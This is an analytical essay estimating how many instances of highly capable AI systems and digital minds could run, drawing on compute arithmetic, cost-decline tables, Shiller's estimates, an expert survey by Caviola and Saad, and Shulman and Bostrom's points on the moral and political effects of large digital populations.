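A company that has built one system ten times as capable as a person could start a second within minutes if it had spare hardware. Animal populations grow more slowly because each new member needs food and usually a long time to develop. The human population took 48 years to double from four billion to eight, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that population changes that would take people centuries could happen among digital minds in a fraction of a human lifetime.

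Bacteria, like software, can multiply quickly. One that divides every 20 minutes has more than 100,000 descendants in under six hours, and growth continues until the food runs out. Ecologists call the population an environment can support its carrying capacity. For software, this is the available computing power divided by the amount one instance needs. A digital population can reach that limit almost at once, because each copy starts with everything the original has learned. After that, the population grows only as fast as people add hardware or use existing hardware more efficiently.

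### How many copies one cluster could run

The computers that trained a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. In the same time, a cluster can therefore run a model on three times as many tokens as it can train it on. If a model has $P$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, the number of instances that the cluster can then run at $r$ tokens a second each is

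$$\frac{6PD}{2P\,T\,r}=\frac{3D}{T\,r}.$$

The model's size cancels out of this calculation. A cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could generate 45 trillion in the next 90, or about 5.8 million a second. At 50 tokens a second each, it could run about 116,000 instances. This counts every separate stream of work as an instance, even if several share a chip. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 560,000 full-time employees. Many jobs need fewer tokens. At about 17 tokens a second, the pace in Chan and colleagues' research tasks, the same cluster could run about 330,000 instances.

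The calculation omits several things, including reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train models. Omitting it makes the count too low. If reinforcement learning took as much computing as training on the 15 trillion tokens of text, and all the training still took 90 days, the cluster would have to be twice as large and could run twice as many instances.

Other omissions make the count too high. Chips are less efficient when they generate text for users because they have to wait for data from memory. Instances also have to read, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token. Suppose writing a token takes four times as much computing as the simple count assumes, and an instance reads three tokens, at no loss of efficiency, for each one it writes. It then needs seven times as much computing, and the cluster can run only about 16,500 instances. Long documents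 would lower the number further, and the company will probably want to use some of the cluster to train its next model.

A single cluster could therefore run tens or hundreds of thousands of instances of a system soon after training it. That would be a very large workforce for one company, but far fewer than one instance per person on earth.

### Cheaper copies and more demanding systems

The number of instances a budget can pay for will rise quickly if running costs keep falling. If costs fell fourfold each year, Genewein and colleagues' $1 billion job would cost less than $1,000 after ten years, and the budget for 116,000 instances would pay for 121 billion, or about 15 for every person alive.

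Genewein and colleagues expect at least the mental work AI can do today to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. They call this *cognitive industrialization* and think it highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years. The prices customers pay have fallen more than fourfold a year. One analysis they cite found falls of 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and another found an average of 13-fold. But some of the fall came from suppliers cutting their profit margins to compete, which they can't keep doing for ten years.

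All these numbers describe a system that gets cheaper but no better. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that much useful work might require such systems. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders may both respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it, and neither can safely rely on an older model. Developers might also use much of the extra computing power for research instead of running models for customers.

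The table shows how many instances a fixed budget pays for, assuming the cost of computing falls fourfold a year. It covers two cases, one where the best system stays the same and one where it needs more computing each year.

| Years from now | Same system | Best system needs twice as much each year | Best system needs four times as much each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
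| 2 | 1.9 million | 463,000 | 116,000 |
| 5 | 119 million | 3.7 million | 116,000 |
| 10 | 121 billion | 119 million | 116,000 |

The forecast is about a fixed level of capability, so once some system is ten times as capable as a person, the first column describes what happens to it, even if its successors need far more computing. The last column describes the best system at any given time, which never becomes more common because better systems use up the entire saving. Suppose the first system that is ten times as capable costs $1 billion a year to run. If that cost fell fourfold each year, it would be about $1 million after five years. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, by 1.5-fold a year, it would still be about $17 million after ten. A very expensive first system would therefore delay widespread use by a few years or by decades, depending mostly on whether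 algorithms keep improving.

### Two ways to estimate the number of digital minds

Shiller tried to estimate the number of digital minds, rather than the number of very capable systems. He looks for stable goals, agency, general intelligence, a consistent personality, and the ability to learn and change. A system can qualify as a digital mind without having all five traits.

His first method estimates demand for more than a dozen kinds of product that could use digital minds, including virtual friends, tutors, office workers, robot pets and military drones. For each, he estimates when the first usable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how many of them will adopt it. His median estimates add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. Shiller says in his summary that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but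 the sum of the medians reaches that level only in the middle of the decade. His high estimate for 2050 is 91 billion, nearly 70 times the median.

Adding medians can badly understate a total. Suppose that ten products each have a 40% chance of reaching a billion units and a 60% chance of selling none. Each product's median is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But the average total is four billion units, and if the products succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is only 0.6%.

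Shiller's median estimate of the number of virtual employees is zero even in 2050, though his mean is about 1.3 billion. He expects companies to use plenty of AI for office work but doubts that it will need a personality or lasting goals of its own. A program that does ten accountants' work without either would hardly count as a digital mind, but it might still fit the forecast of a tireless system ten times more capable than a human.

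Shiller's second method starts from the supply of computing:

$$\text{digital minds}=\frac{\text{world AI computing}\times\text{share used for digital minds}}{\text{computing per digital mind}}.$$

In his moderate scenario, yearly spending on AI chips grows tenfold to about $1 trillion by 2032, and computing per dollar doubles four times by the late 2030s. This gives the world about $7.45\times10^{24}$ FLOP/s in 2035. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds, they have $7.45\times10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, needs about $1.4\times10^{12}$ FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second. If a digital mind needs the same, 532 million could run at once. If it needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, 745,000 could.

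| Basis of the estimate | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses, sum of medians | 4.8 million | 253 million | 1.3 billion |
| Computing, small language model | 44 million | 532 million | 2.3 billion |
| Computing, large language model | 760,000 | 9.2 million | 40 million |
| Computing, human brain | 62,000 | 745,000 | 3.3 million |

(The computing rows use the moderate scenario and a 0.01% share. The large model is Llama-3 405B at 100 tokens a second, which needs about $8\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s at two operations per parameter. Shiller gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.)

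The first two rows are within a factor of about two of each other in 2035 and 2050, but that agreement is weak evidence because the 0.01% share is a guess. Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10% and five scenarios for the growth of computing. Across these, his tables for the brain and the small model give between about 1,000 and 222 trillion digital minds in 2050.

His scenarios may also be too low for the near future. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year from his figure for 2025, it would reach about $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP/s in 2030, eight times his moderate scenario and nearly five times his most optimistic one.

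Shiller concludes that a lack of computing is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. That seems right for systems that need as little computing as a small language model. It is less clear for systems that need as much as his estimate for the brain, though companies could devote far more than 0.01% of their computing to them if customers would pay for it. The computing method counts only minds that are active at the same moment. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so hardware that can run one friend continuously could serve up to 28 people if they spread their use evenly.

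### How fast experts expect numbers to grow

Caviola and Saad used a stricter definition, which requires a digital mind to have subjective experience. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters and four people who claimed no specific expertise. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will ever create one. The median estimates of the chance that this happens were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

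The survey then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the *welfare capacity* of a given number of people. Welfare capacity is the capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a morally significant way. The growth rates below follow from the median answers.

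| Equivalent number of people | Median time after the first digital mind | Implied growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | |
| 1 million | 2 years | 1,000-fold in a year |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 10-fold a year |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 4-fold a year |

Growth of 10-fold and 4-fold a year is similar to the rates Genewein and colleagues use for effective compute and falling costs. The much faster start would require a lot of hardware to be available already, which several participants expected. Training takes so much computing that whoever could create one digital mind could soon run thousands or millions, as in the cluster example.

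A trillion digital minds would be much harder to reach. One participant calculated that they would need $10^{27}$ FLOP/s if each used as much computing as Carlsmith estimates the brain does. Shiller's moderate scenario provides only about 3% of that in 2050. To reach a trillion by then, either digital minds would have to use much less computing than a brain, or the supply of chips would have to grow much faster than in that scenario.

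Participants disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Among those who gave a number of years instead of answering "never", the average was about 89 years for a billion and nearly 500 for a trillion, because a few expected very slow growth. The question also assumed that machine learning had produced a digital mind by 2040, which favours short answers because such minds would then probably be fairly easy to make. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part. The professional forecasters gave a median chance of 15% that a digital mind would exist by 2040, compared with 50% among the specialists in AI research and policy, though seven forecasters are too few to show much.

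### What would keep the numbers down

For some uses, another instance would soon cost more to run than its work is worth. Shiller notes that demand for companionship depends on how many people there are and how they spend their days, and each person has time for only so many virtual friends. Demand for research and planning has no such obvious limit. Shulman and Bostrom describe how, if digital minds were copied for as long as it was profitable, their wages could fall to the cost of running them, which might be less than a person needs to live on.

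Electricity would allow many instances to run if each needed little computing. Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about $10^{23}$ FLOP/s of today's chips, not counting cooling. At full efficiency, that would run 71 billion instances if each needed as much computing as the small language model, or 100 million if each needed as much as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

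Governments could also limit numbers directly. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey mentioned bans, caps on how fast companies may create digital minds, and monitoring rules that would become more expensive as the population grew. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit human reproduction too, by requiring permits or proof that the parents could support the child. Such rules would be easiest to enforce in large data centres and much harder to enforce if the system could run on privately owned hardware.

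A large population might also consist mostly of short-lived instances. An operator can delete an old system and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to encourage this, so the number of instances that ever run could be far larger than the number running at any moment.

### What counts as one system?

The number of digital systems depends heavily on what counts as one. Suppose 24 million people each use the same model for an hour a day, spread evenly over the day, and each server handles 100 conversations at once. That is one system if we count models, 10,000 if we count the servers needed, and a million if we count the conversations under way at any moment.

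| What someone counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 1 |
| Servers running the model | 10,000 |
| Conversations in progress | 1 million |
| People with an assistant of their own | 24 million |

All four numbers describe the same machines doing the same work. The estimate of 116,000 instances for one cluster counts streams of work, as in the third row. Shiller counts what users see, so one model that plays a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred digital minds. Caviola and Saad gave participants no rule for counting because they couldn't find a suitable one and thought most answers wouldn't depend much on it. One participant suggested that current language models might have small amounts of experience scattered over enormous numbers of brief moments, in which case it is unclear whether there is any lasting individual to count.

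The most sensible unit to count in this forecast is whatever meets the stated level of capability, whether one instance or a group. The 64 instances that translated Bun worked on one project, and much of their success came from checking one another's work. If it takes 100 instances working together to do ten times as well as a person, a cluster that runs 116,000 instances provides only about 1,160 such systems. Counting this way also avoids treating a million simple chatbots as evidence that very capable systems have become common.

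### Capable instances and conscious beings

Very capable instances could become common without any of them being conscious. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants argued that economically valuable work doesn't require experience, and that present systems, if they aren't conscious, already show that cognitive ability can exist without consciousness. Others thought that intelligence beyond a certain level might bring consciousness with it. On either view, we should expect a billion running copies if they were useful and cheap, so the number of instances can't settle the question.

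Shulman and Bostrom think the number of digital minds would matter a great deal morally if those minds had interests that count for their own sake. Each might need very few resources, so energy that makes little difference to one person could run many of them. Together, their claims to resources could therefore outweigh people's, even if no single digital mind mattered more than a person. For instance, if a government paid everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds, and the number of digital minds grew quickly enough, the payment would have to fall below what a person needs to survive.

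Elections would have the same problem, because if every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could decide the result. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, the law might require them to share their voting power with their copies, and that similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds.
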